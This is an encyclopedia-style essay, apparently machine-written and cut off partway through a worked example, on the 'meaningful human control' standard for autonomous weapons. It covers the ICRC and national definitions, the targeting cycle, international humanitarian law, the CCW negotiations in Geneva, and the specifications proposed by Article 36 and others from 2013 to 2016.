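# Meaningful human control over lethal force, and the objection that it leaves out networked AI

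## The weapons, the law and the negotiating forum

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can find and strike targets by themselves. It requires each attack to be a decision made by people who have enough information, time and power to intervene. The British organisation Article 36 named the standard in 2013, and diplomats, lawyers and philosophers soon took it up. Since 2016 critics have objected that it concentrates on the single weapon and the moment of firing, while armed forces spread the work of finding and choosing targets across linked sensors, software and people. Some of these critics later used the term "networked artificial intelligence" for what the standard leaves out.

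### What makes a weapon autonomous

Most definitions of autonomous weapon systems are based on two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, calls these the "critical functions". An autonomous weapon system performs both without further human action after someone activates it.

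According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an autonomous weapon uses sensors to measure heat, shape, speed, sound or electromagnetic signals. It compares the readings with a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user therefore cannot tell in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. The ICRC (2026) has since made this central to its case for new rules. Such weapons do not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts automatic guns that defend ships against missiles, active protection systems on vehicles, mines and some drones as autonomous weapons. It excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

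Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) draw the lower boundary differently in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They exclude the landmine because it only reacts to a trigger. They require an autonomous system to be able, at least, to change its own internal state in pursuit of a goal without another agent intervening.

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a clear example, and *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), an article on regulating these weapons, cites it. It is a loitering munition, meaning it stays over an area for a long time until a target appears. It targets radars, which it finds by their emissions. The people who launch it choose the area and the kind of signal, but nobody chooses the particular radar.

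The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, by contrast, sit at a ground station, watch video from the aircraft, pick the target and release the weapon. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, places such drones outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons because a human does the targeting and firing. Even so, people often picture these drones when they hear of autonomous weapons.

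The US military's Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, not a weapon. Such software finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Maven combines satellite images with other sensor data and marks possible targets for its users. The ICRC expressly leaves such tools out of its 2025 paper and deals with them elsewhere.

Writers often sort weapons by the human's role in a "loop" of sensing, choosing and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon strikes only on a person's command, as the Reaper does. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects and strikes targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Naval guns in automatic mode are the usual example. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The US and ICRC definitions of autonomous weapons include both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems. The Dutch government's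 2017 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, covers only attacks that no human can stop once under way, so it omits most supervised systems.

That omission matters because, according to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all current autonomous weapons in real time. Armed forces have also mostly used them only against military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians. The ICRC says these limits are eroding as militaries build AI into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets.

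### The targeting process

A strike usually follows a lot of staff work. NATO doctrine divides that work into six phases, and a definition based on the critical functions applies in only one of them.

| Phase | What happens | Does the usual definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | The commander sets the aims of the operation and its limits | No |
| 2. Target development | Analysts gather intelligence, identify and vet possible targets, and put them on lists | No |
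| 3. Capabilities analysis | Staff match targets to weapons and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians | No |
| 4. Decision and assignment | The commander approves targets and assigns units to them | No |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | A unit plans the mission, finds or confirms the target, and strikes | In part: the search, the selection and the strike, where a weapon performs them without a person |
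| 6. Assessment | Analysts judge the result and advise whether to strike again | No |

The phases are less distinct in war than on paper. Planned strikes draw on lists that analysts may have built over months. When a target turns up unexpectedly, a unit may have to find, identify, track, approve and hit it within minutes, so much of the work of phases 2 to 4 takes place during phase 5. Taddeo and Blanchard, drawing on earlier work by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, add that the decisions range from the political level to the tactical and are often interconnected.

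Much of what decision-support software does falls in phases 2 and 3. If a program puts a building on the target list and a pilot later bombs the building, no autonomous weapon was involved under the usual definition, however much the program influenced the choice. *Stepping back from the brink* sets the earlier stages aside in a footnote, which suggests that the debate generally excluded them. Switzerland's definition was an exception because it referred to weapon systems that partly or fully replace a human in tasks governed by the laws of war, "notably in the targeting cycle".

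The boundary is uncertain even within phase 5. The political scientist Heather Roff objected to the American phrase "select and engage" because it leaves open whether selecting includes detecting. If it does not, a reader may assume that a person does the detecting and overlook the ethical and technical questions about machine detection. The ICRC had addressed this by 2016, when it spelled out "select" as searching, detecting, identifying, tracking and selecting.

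### What the law asks, and of whom

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, matter most here. All three appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the ICRC holds that they also bind states that have not joined the treaty, as customary law.

*Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as warships, are military by nature. Others, such as houses or bridges, become lawful targets only through their use or circumstances, and can lose that status when these change. People are harder to classify. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and a soldier gains it immediately on surrendering or being incapacitated by wounds. The ICRC gives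 the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief acting for private gain remains protected, but one acting to help the enemy is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts. A sensor would register the same movements in both cases. The ICRC concludes that autonomous weapons can hardly comply with the rule when their targets are people.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. No formula exists for this comparison. The Australian article points out that humans' success in applying the test is also doubtful.

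*Precautions in attack* require those responsible to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must verify the target, choose means that reduce the harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

Machines owe none of these duties. Additional Protocol I addresses several of the precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In the working draft of their expert group, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the states negotiating on autonomous weapons provisionally agreed that the law binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not machines. A commander who launches a Harpy must judge whether what it will do is lawful, and remains answerable for that judgement.

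Lawyers disagree about how hard this is to satisfy. The Australian article argues that existing law is sufficient because a commander can take the precautions while planning and programming the weapon, provided the planning assumptions stay true for as long as it operates. In an empty desert or under the sea, they may well do so. The ICRC accepts that some uses are lawful, but wants a treaty to prohibit weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Both positions make legality depend on how stable the surroundings are between activation and strike, but they differ on how often real battlefields are that stable.

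### Where one attack ends

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, any act of violence against the adversary is an attack, even if the side committing it is defending itself. This definition is seldom difficult to apply when a gunner fires at a visible tank, but it becomes difficult when a weapon searches for its own targets, because the person's act and the violence are then separated in time and place.

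Suppose a commander sends out a system that searches an area for six hours and can strike ten radars. One reading of the law treats the whole operation as a single attack. The commander then makes one proportionality judgement, weighing the total expected civilian harm against the total expected military advantage, so the advantage from other strikes can outweigh the harm from hitting a radar beside a school. Another reading treats each strike as a separate attack that begins when a radar triggers it. The harm at the school is then weighed separately, but no human makes that judgement at the time the law requires it.

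The ICRC proposes a middle position. In its view, an attack occurs each time the system selects and engages a specific person or object, and every such attack begins when a human activates the system. Its main argument is that the law requires human assessments, and after activation it is too late to make them. It also points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from when soldiers lay the mine, not when someone steps on it. On this reading, the commander in the example must be satisfied before launch that every strike the system might make in the area during the six hours would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets and conditions of use.

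This is the ICRC's submission, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ. The definition of an attack matters because a demand for human control over "each attack" requires tight control if an attack is one strike on one object, but little if an attack can last all day and cover a province.

### The forum in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. A Group of Governmental Experts has handled the discussions since 2017. Like the conferences of the parties, it decides by consensus, so any one state can block a text or bargain it down. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties failed in November 2026 to agree on a mandate to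 negotiate a binding instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026), a majority of the parties can start negotiations without consensus by having a conference convened under Article 8 of the convention.

### How a definition sets the agenda

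Consensus gives every state a reason to fight over definitions, because the talks cannot restrict a weapon that falls outside the definition. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets" without further human input after activation, even if an operator can override it. This includes the Harpy and a ship's gun in automatic mode. In 2018, the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a standard that both weapons fall far short of.

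Under the American definition, the talks concern weapons that armed forces already own, while under the British one they concern machines that nobody has built. Taddeo and Blanchard note that Britain could therefore declare that it had no plans to acquire autonomous weapons and still develop increasingly autonomous systems. China's 2018 list of characteristics had a similar effect. It included being impossible to stop once started and killing people regardless of circumstances, which describes a weapon that hardly any army would want.

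The expert group adopted its own wording on 4 September 2026. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes its core as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. Hours before the adoption, the chair stated, according to a United Nations transcript, that the test is a system's capability, not its purpose or primary function. This is far closer to the American approach than to the British one of 2018.

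The phrase "operating together" may also cover more than a single weapon. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean parts that a weapon needs in order to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not qualify, since the battery can fire without it. The new wording drops that requirement. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, one node may detect a target, another validate it and a third strike, and the roles may change from one engagement to the next. Sari argues that nobody could then say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. States might even have to review the legality of sensors and software that are not weapons, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of every new weapon.

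The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one. Israel's delegate, speaking about a closely related draft in another United Nations transcript, welcomed the change because it eased Israeli concerns that "functionally integrated" was too broad, the opposite of Sari's worry. The states agreed on a text but disagreed about whether it covers more of a network or less.

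## 2012 to 2014: how the phrase was coined and taken up

Autonomous weapons became a subject of wide public dispute in November 2012, when two American documents with very different aims came out within days of each other. The legal scholars Anderson and Waxman (2017) date the debate from the documents' release in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*.

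Deputy secretary Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported the following week that the directive was meant to make failures leading to "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. Human error, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks were among the possible causes. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

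That wording commits the Pentagon to less than it may seem to. "Appropriate" lets the level of human judgment vary with the weapon and the mission. A commander who decides to launch a weapon into an area also exercises judgment over the use of force, so the rule does not clearly require anyone to approve the particular target. Anderson and Waxman note that the Pentagon assumed more automation, up to autonomy in some circumstances, was a legitimate aim of weapons design.

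The Pentagon last updated the directive in January 2023, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that this is the policy's first fixed revision schedule.

The other document was *Losing Humanity*, a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It called for a treaty to ban the development, production, transfer and use of "fully autonomous" weapons before anyone had fielded them. The ban was to cover both weapons with no human in the loop and weapons that operators could override in principle but supervised too little to override in practice.

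Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons could not comply with the laws of war, however advanced artificial intelligence became. Anderson and Waxman objected that nobody could know this about technology so far in the future. They also thought the two sides were talking past each other, since the Pentagon was writing rules for weapons in development and Human Rights Watch was making predictions about the long run. Human Rights Watch did not trust the directive to last. Its question-and-answer document *Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) describes the directive as embracing human supervision only "for the time being".

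### What Article 36 was answering

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) introduced the phrase "meaningful human control". The group, which shares its name with the treaty article on the legal review of new weapons, had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012, some months before Human Rights Watch did. It hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 23 April 2013 and published *Killer Robots*, a paper on British policy, the same day, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

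The paper criticised a contradiction in the British government's statements. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, without a supervisor's approval. This would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles. The ministry acknowledged that such a system would be hard and expensive to build and certify, but expected the necessary artificial intelligence in less than 15 years.

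Both statements could be true only if "human control" meant very little. Article 36 observed that a person would always set some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and that this was clearly not enough. A minister illustrated the problem in a parliamentary debate that June, which Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces. After repeating Lord Astor's pledge, the minister added that some defensive systems could already run in automatic mode, but that "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters".

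Article 36 therefore asked Britain to commit to "meaningful" control and to spell out what that involved. It initially proposed that the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects, that a person must start the attack by a positive action, and that these people must be accountable for the outcome.

The underlying disagreement was about what kind of thing the law is. The ministry had described proportionality as a problem that is difficult "for a machine to solve", which implies that it has a solution. Article 36 replied that no one can say at what point civilian harm becomes excessive, so each case requires a moral judgement. It added that the laws of war get their force from people who repeatedly choose to obey them, and that this choice has value only if they are free to do otherwise. A machine could make the same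 choice only if it were free to break the law, and hardly anyone would argue for deploying such a machine.

This argument does not depend on machines making more mistakes than soldiers, so better sensors would not refute it. But someone who cares mainly about the number of civilians killed may not find it decisive, and it leaves open how close to the strike the human judgement has to come.

### Why "individual attacks"

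Article 36 dealt with closeness by specifying that humans must control each individual attack. It accepted that one attack could involve several target objects. But in its view, human control is no longer meaningful if a weapon moves from one attack to the next when each requires a fresh assessment of the target and its surroundings.

The focus on individual attacks came from the law. In a memorandum for diplomats, Article 36 (2014) explained that commanders must make their legal judgements about individual attacks, and that states should therefore discuss where an attack begins and ends. By April 2016 Article 36 was warning that autonomy might stretch the idea of an attack from a local engagement to a whole operation, and that an operation judged lawful as a whole could then hide unlawful strikes. National legal reviews of new weapons would be a poor safeguard, because the weapon under review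 would itself loosen the test reviewers applied to it.

Weapons already in service showed how a commander could control an attack when a machine makes the final selection. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), an earlier memorandum, gives the example of sensor-fused munitions such as the SMArt 155. The commander chooses the area, and the munition searches it and strikes the first object that matches its target profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. The commander's control therefore depends on the target profile, the size of the area and the length of the search. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can know what else is there.

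The British Brimstone anti-tank missile, which Article 36 discussed in 2014, works similarly. Its users can program it to start searching only after it reaches a given point, or to accept targets only inside a set area. These limits were not enough in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a person to monitor each engagement until impact, so Britain had to add a means of human oversight. How much control a design allowed thus depended partly on the war in which soldiers used it.

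Although these examples each concern a single munition, Article 36 describes an autonomous weapon in both memoranda as a set of separate parts that work together, including sensors, targeting algorithms and the weapon itself. An endnote citing a 2012 article by Peter Asaro adds that the parts need only a communications link, so a computer almost anywhere in the world could use information from a surveillance drone to direct a strike by a weapon in a third place. The idea of a weapon spread over a network was therefore present from 2013, but in the endnote's example no person intervenes or supervises at any stage. The harder case, in which linked software prepares a decision that a person formally takes, entered the argument separately.

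### The two premises

Article 36 later reduced the case for its standard to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. It follows that some human control is necessary and that it must have some substance, a threshold Article 36 calls "meaningful."

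Article 36 had already illustrated both in its 2013 memorandum. For the first, it imagined a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting back to an operator, and it doubted that any state would defend such a weapon. For the second, it imagined an operator who presses the button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That operator is in the loop, so whether a person is in the loop cannot settle whether anyone is in control.

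A government gives up almost nothing by accepting the first premise. It describes a widely shared opinion, and even a state that wants autonomous weapons can agree with it, because some person will always decide to switch them on. The second premise is more demanding, and it applies beyond autonomous weapons, since a person fires the weapon in the example. The problem is the computer that turns on the light, which is in effect a very crude decision-support system. Article 36 presented the case as a test of what control means and did not ask how the computer had found the target, though anyone who accepts the premise has a reason to ask.

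Neither premise locates the threshold. It could lie anywhere between an operator who knows nothing and a commander who personally examines every target.

### From London to Geneva

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces much of the phrase's vocabulary to earlier sources. In 2010 a group of experts convened in Berlin by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members included staff of Article 36, warned of "the loss of human control" over the use of lethal force and the conduct of war. The Pentagon's directive also used "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. UNIDIR nevertheless credits Article 36 with coining "meaningful human control". In UNIDIR's view, the phrase added an explicit demand about the quality of control and an implicit assignment of responsibility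 to people for each attack.

At almost the same time, Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called in an April 2013 report for moratoria on these weapons until states could discuss them. According to *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, Heyns's report led two dozen states to speak about them at the UN for the first time. By November the clinic, which was campaigning for a ban, counted at least 30 states that had expressed concern.

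That month the parties to the CCW agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador who chaired them, told Arms Control Today that it would be "a first step toward building a common understanding" of the questions. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) calls it the first multilateral discussion of the subject. Boillot, speaking for Article 36, asked the delegates to explain how their armed forces controlled the weapons they already had, and to support a legal requirement of meaningful human control over individual attacks (*Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*). UNIDIR reports that many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, while others said it needed further work.

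The phrase was attractive partly because it shifted the debate from autonomy to human control. Diplomats could discuss what people must do, whatever the machine, without having to agree on what "autonomy" meant or guess what engineers might build. UNIDIR thought this approach was accessible to governments with little technical knowledge. It also left room for ethical concerns that a narrow discussion of technology or law would push aside.

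The other attraction was that the phrase could mean different things to different governments. UNIDIR describes two readings of "human control". In the first, an operator watches the system and makes every critical decision, including whether to attack a given target. In the second, people exercise enough control by designing a system that works reliably and predictably, so nobody has to be in the loop for each attack. Campaigners for a ban could argue that autonomous weapons inherently fail the standard, and a government developing such weapons could say that careful design met it. Britain and the United States already had policies that called for human control or human judgment, so neither would have had to change much to accept the principle.

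UNIDIR's favourable assessment was not wholly independent, since Richard Moyes of Article 36 took part in the expert meeting on the concept that the institute held in May 2014. But UNIDIR also noticed that people were repeating the phrase without saying what humans were supposed to control. Human Rights Watch (2013) had changed what was to be controlled when it took up the wording at the CCW in November, and Heyns had changed it again in a speech in Florence the following April.

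| Who, and when | What people must have | Over what |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department, November 2012 | "appropriate levels of human judgment" | the use of force |
| British government, March 2013 | "human control" | the operation of weapons systems |
| Article 36, April 2013 | "meaningful human control" | individual attacks |
| Human Rights Watch, November 2013 | "meaningful human control" | targeting and kill decisions |
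| Christof Heyns, April 2014 | "meaningful control" | each decision to launch a potentially deadly attack |

What is to be controlled matters at least as much as the adjective placed before "control". An army might show that it controls "the operation of weapons systems" by testing them well and training their crews, but control over individual attacks requires a person's judgement each time. "Targeting" may include the staff work before a strike, while Heyns's version applies at the launch. UNIDIR raised this point too, listing intelligence collection, target identification and the proportionality calculation among the processes that soldiers include in "control", and asking whether meaningful human control was equally necessary at each stage.

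Delegates in May 2014 also heard proposals for a different starting point. One was to judge a weapon only by how predictably it would comply with existing law. Engineers could in theory measure this before deployment, but UNIDIR warned that test conditions might not match the battlefield, and that the approach assumed the law already covered every ethical concern. Another was to require human intent behind every lethal attack. It was unclear whose intent would count, and a designer's programming might be enough to qualify. UNIDIR considered meaningful human control broad enough to include both ideas, so their supporters had no need to oppose it.

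### The complaint that nobody knew what it meant

Critics soon objected that "meaningful" was undefined. UNIDIR itself called the word inherently subjective, because people looking at the same facts can disagree about whether a person's role was meaningful.

Article 36 replied in 2016 that the critics had misunderstood the phrase's purpose. It had offered the phrase to structure the debate, and the word "meaningful" mainly signalled that states still had to define the control they wanted. It argued that they would have to do the same if they chose "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary". Article 36 preferred "meaningful" because it was general, whereas "appropriate" depended on context, and because it suggested human meaning instead of an administrative procedure. It also suspected that some diplomats disliked the phrase because no state had invented it. Roff and Moyes wrote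 in a briefing paper that year, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, that the particulars had been "left open so as to foster conversation and agreement".

The record mostly supports them. The April 2013 paper presented its three requirements as an incomplete list, and the November 2013 memorandum consists largely of questions for states. UNIDIR added a legal precedent. The laws of war prohibit "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects", but the treaties define neither term.

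The reply works well against anyone who merely prefers another adjective, but less well against the worry that a government could endorse the phrase and change nothing. Article 36 raised this worry itself in 2013, when it warned that British policy might prove "so ambiguous as to be meaningless" and called for a "robust definition". The British Ministry of Defence has since adopted the phrase. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the ministry's policy as "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement", which brings back the dependence on context that Article 36 had wanted to avoid.

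Leaving the term open also postponed a difficulty that arose as soon as anyone proposed minimum standards for meaningful control. Delegates heard one set of standards at the May 2014 meeting. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military technology whom UNIDIR cites, pointed out that many existing weapons that nobody objected to would fail them.

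## 2014 to 2016: what meaningful control was said to require

The standards Scharre criticised came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its statement to the May 2014 meeting gave three minimum conditions. The commander needs "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack, and must be able to respond if anything has changed since the planning stage. Someone must be actively mentally engaged in the attack and have time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

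In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) pointed out that few weapons in history would meet a standard that required full knowledge of the target area and the ability to call back a weapon after launch. People have fought without that knowledge since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. If soldiers have almost never had meaningful control, they argued, the concept cannot show what autonomy would change.

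Their primer, a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), started with weapons that people already accepted. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, learns everything about the target from sensors and computers, and relies on a computer to guide the missile. A pilot who bombs a planned target may have had no part in choosing it, because lawyers, staff and commanders had already done so. At least 30 countries had supervised defensive systems. The crews of these systems set the rules of engagement and decide when to switch the weapons on or off, but do not approve each shot.

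Horowitz and Scharre considered all of these people to have meaningful control, and derived three components from what they had in common. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

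A definition based on existing practice will always count that practice as acceptable. This avoids absurd results, but the definition can't be used to judge whether existing practice is good enough. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, which the primer itself cites as a real case of the accountability problem that meaningful control should solve. In April, CNAS (2015) told delegates that the components described how people controlled non-autonomous weapons, which was a separate matter from whether the CCW should adopt the concept.

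### Article 36's four elements

Article 36 published a fuller list in April 2016, for the CCW's third meeting of experts. Its 2013 list had asked for information, a positive human action and accountability. The new one added demands on the technology and a chance to intervene:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, seldom fails, fails safely when it does, and works in a way that its practical users can understand.
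- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. This includes which objects fit the target profile, whether or not the commander wants to hit them, and how widely the warhead's effects spread.
- A person judges and acts in time, and there is a potential for timely intervention. Information about a place goes out of date, so the decision to activate the weapon must come while it still holds.
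- People are accountable to a certain standard. This applies to the commander and also to the wider system that makes and maintains the technology and supplies the information.

On the third element, the April paper says that a system operating for a long period "may" need a means of intervention, but the version of the argument printed in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting held that March, says that it "will" need one.

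The most useful idea in the list is predictability, which Article 36 treats mainly as a property of a weapon in a particular place. A munition may respond to a tank in the same way every time and still surprise its user in an unfamiliar town. For places of equal complexity, a larger search area or a longer search therefore means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change after launch. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

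Article 36 set no threshold for any of the elements. It acknowledged that each would need a test of how much is enough, but left those tests to states.

### Control before, during and after an attack

Roff and Moyes used the same four elements in their briefing paper for the meeting, but asked when people should exercise control. Before a war, designers, buyers and trainers should build it in and say where a weapon will behave predictably. Roff and Moyes recalled that biologists halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but doubted that weapons engineers would restrain themselves unless others demanded it. During the fighting, a commander weighs what a weapon will probably do in a specific place against the risks. Afterwards, courts and armed forces hold people responsible.

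For this last stage, the paper mentions Roff's suggestion that commanders treat advanced autonomous weapons like the marine mammals that navies use to find mines and divers. A commander who trained or looked after one of these animals badly would be guilty of dereliction of duty.

Roff and Moyes argue that control before and after an attack cannot replace control during it, because the need for human control over attacks is what makes control at the other stages necessary. They also argue that a person must make the legal judgement at the tactical level, where units fight, so an order from someone directing a whole campaign is not enough. On their account, good design alone cannot satisfy the standard. The ICRC set out similar stages of development, activation and operation, but left open whether control in the first two could make up for little or no control in the third.

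Roff and Moyes, however, require less on intervention than the International Committee for Robot Arms Control did. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from "another system, process, or human", so an automatic cut-off could qualify.

In *Controlling Humans and Machines*, Smith (2016) explains why "control" allows this. The word can mean commanding an action or only restraining it, so a person and an automated system could each veto the same attack. Smith, a law professor who had studied self-driving cars, feared that a strong norm of human authority would make it harder to impose technical limits on soldiers, such as software that stops a weapon from firing at a hospital.

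### A memorandum in support of a ban

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to the same delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), argues for human control more than it specifies what that control requires. It uses "meaningful human control" to mean control over selecting and engaging targets in individual attacks, not just over whole operations.

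The first reason is moral. A machine cannot understand the value of a life, so letting it decide to take one violates human dignity. Human empathy can also hold back killing only if people choose the target and the moment. The second reason is legal, because telling a fighter from a civilian, as the law requires, may depend on tone of voice or body language. The third is accountability. A court could not punish commanders for the acts of a weapon they had no power to control, but a treaty could make it a crime to use such a weapon, even if it did no unlawful harm.

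The memorandum also cites precedents. A 1907 Hague convention banned unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The bans on chemical and biological weapons are weaker precedents, because someone who releases gas chooses the moment and the first target before losing control of the effects, while someone who lays a mine never chooses the victim.

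A precedent from the law of state responsibility supports the focus on individual attacks. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States was not responsible for violations committed by the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, although it had financed, trained and equipped them. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the violations occurred. The court later confirmed that control over a group's actions in general is not enough.

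Human Rights Watch and IHRC counted at least nine states that mentioned human control at the CCW in 2014 and at least 27 in 2015. The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". Israel considered a new requirement unnecessary because armed forces already exercised such judgment when they designed, tested and deployed weapons. In their memorandum, Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that "control" is more likely than "judgment" to give people the power to reverse a machine's decision.

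The 2016 memorandum concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The clarity of such a ban depends on what "meaningful human control" means, and the memorandum accepts that states would have to agree on a definition. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) later divided the concept into decision-making, technological and operational components.

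| Specification | What the person must know | Stopping the weapon after launch | Where a person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area | Necessary, and quickly | The attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 | Enough to judge whether their own action is lawful | Unnecessary if they understand the weapon | Left open |
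| Article 36, 2016 | The aim, the technology and the context | Possibly necessary for long searches | Each attack |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | The aim, the technology and the context | Necessary, but another system may do it | Each attack, at the tactical level |
| Human Rights Watch and IHRC, 2016 | Not specified | Part of what control should provide | Each attack |

The specifications all require a person to act on information. They differ most over what must remain possible once the weapon is in the air.

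### How an attack can grow

Three of the five specifications depend on the size of "each attack". Article 36 based its position on Additional Protocol I, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether the specific target is a military objective at the time. A machine therefore may not move on to another attack until a person has judged that attack too, and it may not set its own objectives. Programming the judgement in advance does not satisfy the duty, because the law requires a judgement in each case.

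This conclusion holds however capable the machine is, but it depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose lawyers come to accept that a single attack can last an hour, then six hours, then a day. The commander still formally complies by making one judgement per attack, but each judgement covers more streets and more hours, about which the commander knows less. Eventually the judgement is only a guess that the whole operation will do more good than harm, and the rule that people must judge every attack no longer protects anyone in particular.

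Roff and Moyes explain why this could happen without anyone changing the treaty. Nobody has defined the limits of an attack in practical terms, so military practice largely determines them. A weapon that can strike widely scattered objects of one type would change that practice, and therefore what counts as an attack. Just requiring such weapons to comply with the law would then achieve little.

The argument shows that an attack needs a limit, but not where it lies. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes each vehicle in a group of fighting vehicles. This may be reasonable if the group is in a small area that the commander knows. If the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less, and at some point a legal assessment is no longer reasonable. The law does not specify that point. Experts at the ICRC's meeting in March 2016 also left open whether an attack begins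 when the weapon is activated or only when it strikes.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple example shows how much the limits matter. Its figures are assumed, except for the flight times of two loitering munitions, which Roff gave at the ICRC's meeting as four hours for the TARES and 30 minutes for the Hero 30. With both weapons, a person still chose the target and ordered the attack, but Roff thought weapons of this type could become autonomous.

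A commander launches autonomous munitions to destroy military trucks in an area with civilian traffic. The munitions share the search, and there are enough of them that one is always left to strike. For each square kilometre searched for an hour, they encounter eight different civilian vehicles. The software wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000 to its target profile.

Expected wrongful engagements = civilian vehicles met × error rate

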